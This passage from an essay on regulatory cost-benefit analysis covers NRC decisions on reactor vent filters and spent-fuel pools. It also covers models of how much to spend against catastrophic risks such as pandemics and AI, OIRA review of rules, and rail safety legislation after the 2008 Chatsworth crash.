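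The staff changed their minds two years later. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a more detailed study had found meltdowns after a long power failure to be less likely than the staff had thought. Plants were also preparing to pump in water from outside during an accident to cool the melted fuel and protect the containment. This cost little extra because the industry already planned to use the water to comply with the vent order. Even without a filter, the risk of fatal cancer was less than a tenth of the level allowed by the safety goal. Satorius proposed a rule to make the vents and water supply permanent requirements, but the commissioners decided the existing order was enough.

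The commissioners ordered the stronger vent even though its estimated benefits were less than half its cost, but they refused to order a filter that cost twelve times its estimated benefits. These decisions do not fit the claim that agencies treat unquantified harms as zero.

However, the staff may have underestimated the filter's benefits. One of the main accident scenarios in their 2012 analysis caused $850 million of damage outside the plant. In a more pessimistic simulation, the water inside the containment trapped much less of the radioactive material, and the damage was $33 billion. Preventing that would be worth $11.6 million per reactor, plus $2.8 million for health. With the benefits at the plant, the total is about $15 million, close to the filter's cost. The total would have exceeded the cost if the staff had valued a person-rem at $4,000, a change they were already considering.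 For comparison, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, though that figure covers three melted reactors and dismantling them.

### Moving spent fuel out of pools

Used nuclear fuel stays hot for years, so plants keep it in pools of water. With nowhere to send it, American plants have packed their pools tightly. If an earthquake drained a pool, the fuel could catch fire and release far more radioactive material than most reactor accidents would. Plants could reduce the danger by moving older fuel into dry casks sooner, which would leave less fuel in the pool to burn.

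In 2013 the NRC staff calculated whether to require this. For the group of 31 pools at reactors with Fukushima-style containments, they put the yearly probability of a release at about 5.5 in a million per pool, or once in 180,000 years. The corrected figures in NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013) show how far the result depends on the assumptions:

| Estimate for each pool | Discount rate | Benefit | Cost |
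|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 percent | $0.1 million | $52 million |
| Base case | 7 percent | $7 million | $52 million |
| Base case | 2 percent | About $12 million | $53 million |
| High | 7 percent | $73 million | $52 million |
| High | 2 percent | $123 million | $53 million |

The discount rate makes little difference, as one would expect for a risk over the next few decades. The high estimate passes mainly for other reasons, such as using the earthquake risk at the most exposed site in the group and assuming that a strong earthquake would always make the pool leak.

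NRC's *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* relied on the base case, concluded that moving the fuel sooner would provide only a minor safety benefit, and advised against further study. The commissioners agreed in 2014 and closed the issue, but their instructions asked the staff to tell plants about a safer way of arranging the fuel if it proved to have some benefit.

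Macfarlane, who had criticized the pools in a 2003 paper before joining the commission, voted partly against the decision. She complained that the staff had considered only earthquakes as a cause. They had also included dropped casks and loss of cooling, but these made up only about 8 percent of the base-case probability. Macfarlane and another commissioner, William Magwood, also cited the staff's own finding, reported by ExchangeMonitor, that a fire in the pool of even a small reactor could make 9,400 square miles uninhabitable and displace 4.1 million people for a long time.

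### Why the damage estimates differ

In two articles from 2016 and 2017, the physicists Frank von Hippel and Michael Schoeppner recalculated the damage from a pool fire. They summarized the results in *Science* in 2017 with Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists. They estimated the average damage at about $2 trillion, with about 8 million people forced to move. By their account, the NRC's average was $125 billion.

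Distance explains much of the gap. The NRC's base case counted no harm more than 50 miles from the plant, although wind can carry radioactive smoke much farther. When the staff removed this cutoff for the group of 31 pools, the radiation dose that the measure would prevent rose from 1,740 to 11,120 person-rem per pool. The base case therefore left out about 84 percent of the avoided dose. An NRC employee, Brian Wagner, formally dissented and criticized the staff for concentrating on the estimate with the 50-mile cutoff, according to a letter published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group.

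The rest of the gap depends largely on how long people stay away. Von Hippel and his colleagues say the NRC assumed that crews could clean up the contaminated land within a year. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many people had to stay away much longer, and some never returned. Each additional year adds to the loss of homes and businesses. A stricter standard for letting people return also adds to the loss by keeping more property empty, though it reduces their radiation dose.

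The larger damage estimate is enough to reverse the NRC's conclusion. It is 16 times the NRC's average, and multiplying the base-case property benefit of $5.35 million by 16 gives about $86 million per pool, well above the $52 million cost. The calculation is rough because pools differ, but it keeps the NRC staff's accident probability and 7 percent discount rate.

That probability is also disputed. The staff's low estimate was about a fifth of the base case, and at that level the measure would fail even with $2 trillion of damage. At an NRC briefing covered by ExchangeMonitor, a speaker defending the analysis said the staff had used "multiple layers of conservatism". Von Hippel and his colleagues object that the staff left out terrorist attacks, whose probability nobody knows. No country has had a large fire in a spent fuel pool, so we can't tell from experience which side is closer to the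 true probability.

The critics are right about the 50-mile cutoff, though. There is no good reason to count a family 49 miles from a fire and ignore one 51 miles away, even if an analyst is unsure how likely the fire is. The published calculations made this omission easy to find, but the commissioners closed the issue anyway.

### Whether the measures were worth their cost

The commission's defenders can cite a letter, published by the NRC, in which its outside advisers on reactor safety agreed that the pools met the safety goals "with orders of magnitude margin" whether or not plants packed them tightly. The filters also look like a poor way to save lives. Installing them at all 31 reactors would have cost about $500 million and, on the staff's main estimate, prevented about 6,400 person-rem of radiation exposure over 25 years. If each person-rem carries a 0.06 percent chance of fatal cancer,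 the filters would have prevented about four deaths, at more than $100 million each.

Strict nuclear rules could also cause deaths by encouraging the use of coal and gas, much as Breyer had warned strict judicial review could. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose in Japan after the country shut its reactors following the Fukushima accident, and that people then used less heating in cold weather. They concluded that the reduced heating caused more deaths than the accident did.

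A filter is a much smaller burden than a national shutdown, and most plants could have afforded one. But some American reactors were already losing money because of competition from cheap natural gas. The owner of Vermont Yankee, one of the 31 reactors, announced in 2013 that it would close the plant for economic reasons.

Even a small increase in the risk of closure could outweigh the deaths a filter prevents. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that gas power in Europe caused 2.8 deaths per terawatt-hour, so replacing the reactor with gas would cause about 22 deaths a year. The filter would prevent about 0.005 deaths a year. If requiring a filter raised the chance of closure by more than about 1 in 5,000, the requirement would cause more deaths than it prevented. With the staff's most pessimistic radiation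 estimate, the threshold is about 1 in 500.

This reply is strong if deaths are the main concern. It is weaker against von Hippel and his colleagues, whose estimate consists mostly of lost homes and businesses. The worst outcome of a pool fire may be that millions of people survive but cannot go home, which a comparison of deaths leaves out.

### The order to overhaul the regulator

President Trump strongly disagreed with the critics. In Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025), he accused the commission of having "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" and doing the country great harm as a result. He set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors and ordered the commission to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026.

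The president's complaint and the critics' can both be partly right, because they mostly concern different plants. The backfit tests protect existing reactors from new requirements. A company that wants to build a reactor must meet all the requirements already in force, and it pays for every month the decision takes.

The order also requires the commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, which could change future cost-benefit analyses. Satorius reported that low doses over many years accounted for most of the cancer risk in the accidents his staff studied. If the commission treated such doses as harmless, most of the health benefit of a filter would disappear from the calculation. Much of the benefit of emptying the pools would disappear too, since the people farthest from a fire would receive the lowest doses. In January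 2026 the Department of Energy, which oversees its own reactors, dropped a related principle that required it to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable.

The president has also changed who makes these decisions. In June 2025 he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, who said he was given no cause. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* a year later, a president probably doesn't need cause to dismiss a commissioner.

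## The view that cost-benefit analysis supports more spending on catastrophe

Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made their strongest argument when they extended its cost-benefit analysis to people who live more than 50 miles from a fire. Other scholars want governments to apply the same kind of analysis to the disasters that could kill the most people.

### Posner's inverse calculation

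Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis supports spending more to guard against catastrophes. His *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. A warning system would probably cost less each year than the value of those lives, but moving everyone away from the coast would usually cost more.

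For many catastrophes nobody knows the probability, so Posner worked backwards from what governments spend:

Implied yearly probability = yearly spending on prevention ÷ loss if the disaster happens

If the implied probability is far below the best estimate of the real one, the government is spending too little. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, and Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report on one of his talks, give these figures:

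| Disaster | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | $4 million | $3 quadrillion | 1 in 750 million |
| Engineered plague that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 |
| Abrupt climate change | $1.7 billion | $67 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |

The asteroid case is the most convincing because astronomers can estimate the probability from orbits and old craters. They put it at about 1 in 250,000 a year, which is 3,000 times the implied figure. Insurance Journal (2017) calculates that the expected loss at that probability is $12 billion a year.

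Parson points out that the right budget depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove, whereas Posner compares total spending with the total expected loss. Posner's comparison therefore does not show that governments should spend $12 billion a year. The right budget would be zero if nothing could stop an asteroid, and small if prevention were easy. By about 2011 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across, for far less than $12 billion a year. But Posner was right that $4 million was too little. Even if a 1 percent increase in spending had cut the probability of an impact by only 0.1 percent, the best budget would have been about $700 million.

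Posner's other two cases are weaker. A writer in *Reason* objected that he had counted only research on biological defense and ignored intelligence, military operations and ordinary medical research. The writer guessed that total spending implied a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That guess is too high, since a probability of 1 in 1,000 would require spending $1 trillion a year, more than the defense budget at the time. On climate, Parson added spending that Posner had left out and moved the disaster a few decades into the future, which raised the implied probability to about 1 in 10,000 a year. Parson thought this was close to the real figure, so spending might be about right or might need to rise as much as tenfold.

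### A program for the next decade

Unlike Posner, Shulman and Thornley compare the cost of a particular program with the risk it would remove, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10 percent for an AI disaster, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Others give very different figures, especially for AI. Together, Ord's estimates imply a 17 percent risk over the century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

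Their program includes vaccines against the most dangerous families of viruses, a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They calculate its value to Americans as follows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Assumed cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Expected American deaths avoided | 181,500 |
| Value at a VSL of $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
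| Value after discounting for ten years at 7 percent | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | $517 billion |
| Cost of the program | Less than $400 billion |

The program passes even though they used the lowest VSL in the Department of Transportation's range and a high discount rate. They also assumed that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3 percent discount rate and a cut of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

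The assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk has much less support than the other figures. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine all the ways the decade might go, given what we know, and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of every 1,000. This restates the assumption so that it sounds modest, but provides no evidence for it. On their cautious figures, the program breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is 3 percent of the risk they estimate, but if the true risk were a tenth as large, the program would have to eliminate about a third of it.

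The program also combines items with very different costs. Of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemize, about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the estimated risk. In principle, low-cost work on AI could make the whole program pass a cost-benefit test even if other items were wasteful. Shulman and Thornley have a good answer for the pandemic items, and it doesn't require forecasting anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad has struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic items cost per year.

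The case for the AI items depends entirely on such forecasts, but the items cost so little that cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000 would cover their cost.

These figures count only American lives. Under the cautious assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would fail a cost-benefit test for the United States alone, but would pass easily if other countries shared the cost.

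### When the payment exceeds a year's income

If the value of a statistical life is $13 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $130,000 per person. A family of four would have to pay $520,000 to remove that risk for everyone in it. American economic output is about $85,000 per person a year, so most families could not come close to paying that amount at once.

Economists usually derive the VSL from risks of around 1 in 10,000. Applying it to a 1 percent risk assumes that people would pay 100 times as much to avoid a risk 100 times as large. That is reasonable while the payments are small. But as people give up more of their income, they have to cut food and housing instead of luxuries, so each further dollar is harder to give up. Parson, citing work by Ronald Howard, says the VSL is roughly constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

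Shulman and Thornley stay within that limit. Their program would cut each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800 and cost about $1,200 a person over the decade. Removing a 1 percent risk is well outside the limit, so an analyst has to model how the sacrifice grows with the size of the risk reduction.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds such a model. He was encouraged by COVID-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. His model has a single chance that AI kills everyone, at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. Spending can remove only part of the risk, and it has diminishing returns.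 In his main case:

Remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^S

Here S is total spending, measured in years of GDP. With no spending the risk is 1 percent. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving 0.75 percent. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations. He then looks for the yearly budget at which another dollar would do as much good in consumption as in safety:

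| Assumption changed | Best budget, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the main assumptions drawn at random, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent. The average budget was 8.1 percent of GDP. The budget was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

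These budgets seem too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life people would have left after the decade at about 120 years' income, so the protection is worth about 0.4 years' income. In the March 2025 version, he appears to count ten years of spending when he calculates the protection but only one year when he calculates the cost.

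If every year's spending counted as a cost, the first dollar would buy about 42 cents' worth of protection, and the best budget in the main case would be zero. The best budget would be positive only if the risk were above about 2.4 percent, and at a risk of 5 percent it would be about 8 percent of GDP a year. A large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, so the correction does not rule out a large budget, but a 1 percent risk would not justify one in this model.

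This does not undermine Shulman and Thornley's result, because they assume that the first few hundred billion dollars would reduce risk much more. Their program costs about 1.4 percent of a year's GDP, and in Jones's main case the same spending would reduce each person's risk of death by only about a tenth as much as they assume. Their assumption may be closer to the truth for the first measures a government adopts, which are likely to be the cheapest and most effective. But neither they nor Jones measured how much the spending would reduce the risk.

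### Paying with delay

The method can also support taking a large risk. In slides from November, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the start. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. People who gain less from extra consumption would accept 2 percent or less, because they value a longer life more than consuming more. But if the AI also cut death rates in half, even they would accept about 25 percent, because they weigh death from AI the same as death from cancer.

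More recent models consider slowing AI down as well as spending on safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. His main example uses judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of permanently losing control of AI at 75 percent if development runs at full speed. The company could instead devote all its computing power to safety research for a time and then follow its original development path. Its computing power would have grown by then, so development would need a smaller share and the company could keep using the rest for safety. This would lower the risk to 8 percent, and customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

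At a 75 percent risk, almost any delay would be worthwhile. If the risk were 1 percent and losing control would kill everyone, the same plan would remove about 94 percent of the risk, a benefit worth roughly $122,000 a person at a value of a statistical life of $13 million. The delay would still be worthwhile unless five years of AI services were worth more than about $940,000 a person. Delay therefore passes a cost-benefit test at a level of risk for which optimal spending is zero under Jones's corrected model.

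Gan does not count the lives that AI would save, and counting them could change this result. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year, so if AI would halve the death rate, a one-year delay would lead to nearly half as many deaths as the plan prevented, though mostly among older people. The result also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. If it is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan's main example assumes, no plan can satisfy both his monthly limit on risk and his 12-month limit on delay.

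### Weitzman's dismal theorem

These calculations all put a limit on the possible loss. Without one, cost-benefit analysis can fail to give an answer. Suppose that losses ten times larger are only five times rarer:

| Loss | Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 50 | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 250 | $400 million |
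| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,250 | $800 million |

Each class of catastrophe adds twice as much expected loss as the one before, so the total depends on how many classes the analyst includes and has no upper limit. If each class were 20 times rarer than the last, it would add half as much, and the total would never exceed $200 million. Both distributions have fat tails, meaning that extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they grow larger, but only the first has an infinite expected loss.

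Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that common assumptions can imply an infinite expected loss. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are, and that its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the probability of near-zero consumption shrinks more slowly than the value of a dollar grows, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to leave a little more for a future that poor.

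A fat tail is more likely when we know little about a risk. If the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and we know how widely they are spread, extreme outcomes are vanishingly rare. But we usually have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it may be wider than we think. Allowing for this turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail. More data help, but we can never have enough to know the probability of events more extreme than any on record.

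Weitzman applied this to the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He used 22 studies to make a rough estimate of a 5 percent chance that the warming would exceed 7°C and a 1 percent chance that it would exceed 10°C. After allowing for gases that thawing soils would release, he assumed a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain".

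Weitzman did not recommend infinite spending. To get a usable answer, he put a limit on how bad the loss of civilization could be, similar to a value of a statistical life (VSL) for the whole world. The recommended policy depends heavily on that limit and on the shape of the tail, perhaps more than on the discount rate. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the theorem. It is sound practical advice that an analyst who leaves out the worst outcomes should have to explain why they do not matter.

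### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but thought the theorem applied in few real cases. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, describes its conditions as limited. In an earlier draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, he reduced them to a simple test. Let α measure how steeply the value of a dollar rises as people get poorer, and let k measure how quickly the probability of ruin falls as the ruin becomes more complete. The expected loss is finite if:

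k + 2 > α

The expected loss is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite with α = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail therefore makes the expected loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are extremely averse to poverty.

Nordhaus also rejected Weitzman's assumption that harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. Suppose the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion. Under that assumption, it should pay whether the chance of impact is 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 10 billion billion. Ignoring that difference is a mathematical form of probability neglect. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

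An infinite expected loss may not affect the choice of policy. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, their probability is the same whatever the government does, and the analyst can leave them out when comparing policies.

Finally, Nordhaus thought that evidence from past climates limited how sensitive the climate could be, and that the distribution of economic collapses in the historical record did not have a fat enough tail. That record is weak evidence because it cannot include a collapse that ended civilization. David Anthoff and Richard Tol later tested three widely used climate models in *Testing the dismal theorem*. Two did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates.

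Nordhaus is right that Weitzman's theorem does not make cost-benefit analysis impossible. The theorem also does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's argument, because they count deaths among people alive today, which limits the possible loss. With 330 million Americans and a VSL of $13 million, the loss from extinction is at most $4.3 quadrillion for the United States. The theorem still matters for anyone who uses a model without checking how much its results depend on where the tail of the distribution ends.

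### Why the sums do not simply add up

A government that applied cost-benefit analysis to each catastrophe separately could still spend too much. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe, even if the benefit of preventing each one exceeds the cost of doing so.

A family with an income of $100,000 might be willing to pay up to $40,000 to escape either of two disasters. Protection against each costs $35,000, so each passes a cost-benefit test. But paying for one leaves the family with $65,000, and paying for both would leave it with only $30,000, so it may sensibly choose to live with the second danger. An analyst who tests each disaster separately misses this by assuming each time that the family still has its full income.

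The danger from one catastrophe also affects the value of preventing another. Vaccines that would save people from an engineered plague are worth less if the same people are likely to die in a nuclear war. Measures against a single danger can also reduce each other's value. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered disease has a 10 percent chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first probability and better detection would halve the second, so either alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Once one is in place, adding the other reduces it by only 0.25 points.

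The income problem is serious for budgets like those in Jones's model. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's program, which would cost about 0.14 percent of GDP a year and leave people almost as able to pay for other protection as before. Overlap matters more for their program because several of its measures address the same dangers. The government should assess what each measure would add to a program that already includes the others.

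### Tiny probabilities

Counting only the deaths of people alive today keeps the expected loss finite, but the calculation can still be abused. If the extinction of Americans would cost $4.3 quadrillion, removing a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth $4.3 billion. Anyone who wants that much money for a project can claim that the project would reduce the risk by one in a million, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the analyst also counts a thousand future people for every person alive today, the same claim justifies $4.3 trillion.

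Posner's analysis of a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory shows how much an invented probability can matter. A few people worried that the collider might create strange matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner put the project's net benefits at $400 million before counting this risk. He assumed a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, which gave an expected loss of $500 million, so the project failed the cost-benefit test. Physicists had published upper limits on the probability that ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year. With those limits, the same method gives expected losses ranging from $100 billion to $10,000.

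Posner tried to restrain such calculations by valuing lives at about a hundredth of the usual amount when the risk was below one in a million. This led him, absurdly, to put the loss from an asteroid that killed all 6 billion people then alive at $600 trillion, but the loss from a more likely one that killed 1.5 billion at $3 quadrillion. According to Healy's *Invading the Moon* (2004), Posner acknowledged that putting a price on extremely unlikely disasters was essentially arbitrary.

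Shulman and Thornley propose a better limit on this spending, under which governments would count future generations only as far as living people will pay to protect them. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. Shulman and Thornley reject the argument that governments should prevent extinction at almost any cost for the sake of people who might live in the future, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk.

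Tiny probabilities can also count against a project. Econlib (2016) quotes the science writer Ronald Bailey, who asked why nobody applied Weitzman's reasoning to the chance that bad government policy would wreck civilization. A pathogen laboratory built to prevent a plague might release one, and a rule that slowed careful AI companies might give the lead to reckless ones. An analyst who includes a one-in-a-million chance that a measure saves the world should include a similar chance that it destroys it. Without evidence about which chance is larger, the two should roughly cancel.

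The objection is therefore strongest when both the danger and the remedy's effect are guesses, as with the collider. It is weak against asteroid surveys or protection from another pandemic like COVID-19, because past events show roughly how often the harm occurs. AI falls between these cases. Many researchers put the danger at several percent, which is far from tiny, but the effect of any one safety project is still a guess. The AI items in Shulman and Thornley's program would pay for themselves if they cut the risk by only 1 in 65,000, but a change that small would be almost impossible to detect.

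## What review has done to safety and AI rules in practice

Cost-benefit calculations like these protect people only if they change what the government does. Supporters of OIRA say its review removes rules that cost too much for what they achieve, while critics say it blocks good rules to please industry. The American Constitution Society's *A Lesson in Failure* (2019), a hostile account, cites congressional auditors who found that review can have a major and even decisive effect on regulations. Revesz (2024), who headed OIRA under President Biden, disputes the common story that President Reagan invented central review to stop regulation, and traces its roots to the New Deal. Review may also have little effect either way, and mostly ratify choices that Congress, the president or the agency has already made.

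### Does analysis improve rules?

OIRA reviewed 600 rules in 2006, clearing 27 percent unchanged and 69 percent with changes, according to Hahn and Tetlock's *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008). Hahn and Tetlock surveyed the research on whether such changes had improved rules and found little evidence of a large overall effect, though they could not rule one out.

One test used the agencies' own figures. From 1995 to 2005, agencies put a dollar value on most of the benefits and costs of 95 major rules, and 14 of those rules probably cost more than they were worth. All 14 had passed OIRA review. This shows that OIRA lets some poor rules through, but not how many it stopped. Congress may also have required some of the 14.

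Scott Farrow studied 69 regulations that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991 and compared those the government rejected with those it adopted. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved, though the gap should have been large if reviewers were removing the worst rules. The final rules were also no cheaper per life saved than the proposals, and cost per life saved did not improve over time. This is the most direct evidence that review mostly approves what agencies propose, but it is a weak test of OIRA because the sample begins 14 years before Reagan's order and leaves out any rule that an agency dropped early because it expected trouble in review. Hahn and Tetlock think deterring such rules may be the most important effect of economic analysis.

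People who worked on individual rules give a more favorable account. Richard Morgenstern asked economists about 12 environmental rules they had helped analyze, and they reported that analysis had lowered the cost of all 12 and raised the benefits of five. They were judging their own work, and some said that analysis usually settled details, such as how strict a limit should be, and seldom led the agency to a different kind of solution.

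The best example is lead in gasoline. The Reagan administration took office planning to eliminate the limits on lead. EPA's economists then estimated that a much tighter limit would cost less than $2 billion over four years, and that lower blood pressure among adults alone would be worth more than $18 billion. The administration tightened the limit and let refiners trade permits and save them for later. Letting refiners save permits cut the cost by another $200 million on its own.

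The analyses are often poor, which may explain why they do not have more effect. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley examined 74 analyses of environmental rules from three administrations and found that 69 percent gave no figure for net benefits. They scored each analysis on 76 items, and the average was 30.0 items before the end of 1990 and 30.5 afterwards. A later study that used a different scale, *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, found that quality varied widely and was somewhat better overall, though still not good.

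Agencies also rarely check whether their forecasts came true. In 2005, the White House budget office compared forecasts with results for 47 rules and found that agencies had overestimated benefits much more often than underestimated them. The forecast of benefits for a 1987 limit on workplace formaldehyde was at least ten times too high. But the 47 rules were not a random sample, and Lutter (2013), in *Regulatory policy*, accepted only five later evaluations as suitable, all from the highway safety agency.

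Even a small improvement in rules would justify the cost of reviewing them. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that analyzing and reviewing a major rule costs about $720,000, or $72 million a year for 100 rules. Agencies and companies spend far more than that to carry out a single major rule, so OIRA could fail to improve most of the rules it reviews and still be worth keeping.

### How often agencies price both sides

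A reviewer can compare benefits with costs only if the agency has estimated both. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Digesting the Federal Government's Annual Report on the Benefits and Costs* (2025) gives these counts, which leave out the independent commissions:

| Fiscal year | Major rules reviewed | Rules with benefits and costs in dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 108 | 9 | 8% |
| 2021 | 96 | 8 | 8% |
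| 2022 | 62 | 14 | 23% |
| 2023 | 58 | 19 | 33% |

The share was low in 2020 and 2021 partly because of emergency rules during the COVID-19 pandemic. The improvement since then may only be a return to the earlier level, because an older Mercatus Center paper also put the share at just under a third.

These percentages make agencies look more careless than they are. Many major rules only set the terms on which the government pays out money, as in Medicare, and analysts treat such payments as transfers from one group to another. In fiscal 2023 agencies priced both benefits and costs for 19 rules, only costs for ten and only benefits for one, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025). This imbalance supports the critics who say that unpriced harms are left out of the comparison.

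For the 19 rules with figures for both, annual benefits totaled $49 billion to $78 billion and annual costs $15 billion to $19 billion, in 2022 dollars. Those totals cover too few rules to show that the benefits of regulation as a whole exceed its costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favors less regulation, points out that agencies issued more than 3,000 rules of all kinds in 2023.

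### Lobbying during review

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, measured how much rules change during OIRA review. Of 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, interest groups had lobbied the office about 126, usually at a meeting. For 119 of those, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism software to compare the text the agency sent to OIRA with the text it later published. The average difference was 18 percent and the median 11 percent, which is a lot for documents that had already been through public comment.

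Some of the changes matched what lobbyists wanted. Drug companies met with OIRA about a rule that would take certain inhalers off the market, and one group asked for more time for a common asthma drug. The final rule gave the drug an extra year. The union of Social Security judges also lobbied on a rule that took away the judges' control over when to hold hearings. The final version made that change a three-year pilot program.

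Across all the lobbied rules, each additional group that lobbied was associated with another 0.6 percentage points of changed text, and each meeting attended only by industry with another 2.3 points. The estimate for meetings attended only by public interest groups was larger, at about 5 points each, but it was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be zero or more than 10 points. Haeder and Yackee suggest that business has more influence, but their figures do not establish this. The study also cannot show whether lobbying caused the changes, or whether the changes made the rules stricter or weaker.

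It does show that OIRA's work goes well beyond cost-benefit analysis, since about half of the lobbied rules were too small to need a formal analysis. Sunstein, who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, agrees. In his book *Valuing Life*, he says the office spends more of its time on concerns from other departments than on costs and benefits. He disagrees about the lobbying, saying that pressure from interest groups usually plays no significant role, but he acknowledges that OIRA hears from businesses more often than from public interest groups. Officials may therefore learn more about the side that asks for more meetings, even if they feel no pressure.

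### Automatic brakes for trains

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train whose engineer had been sending text messages ran a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Congress finished work on the Rail Safety Improvement Act within three weeks, and President Bush signed it on October 16.

The law required positive train control on main lines that carry passengers or the most dangerous gases. In this system, a computer on the train receives the signals and speed limits ahead, calculates the train's stopping distance, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not. Congress set a deadline of December 31, 2015.

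Fear after the crash was not the only reason for the law. The NTSB had urged railroads to install such systems for many years, and both houses had been working on rail safety bills before the accident. But the Federal Railroad Administration had long doubted that the safety benefits would cover the cost, and its analysis of the 2010 rule that put the law into effect confirmed the doubt:

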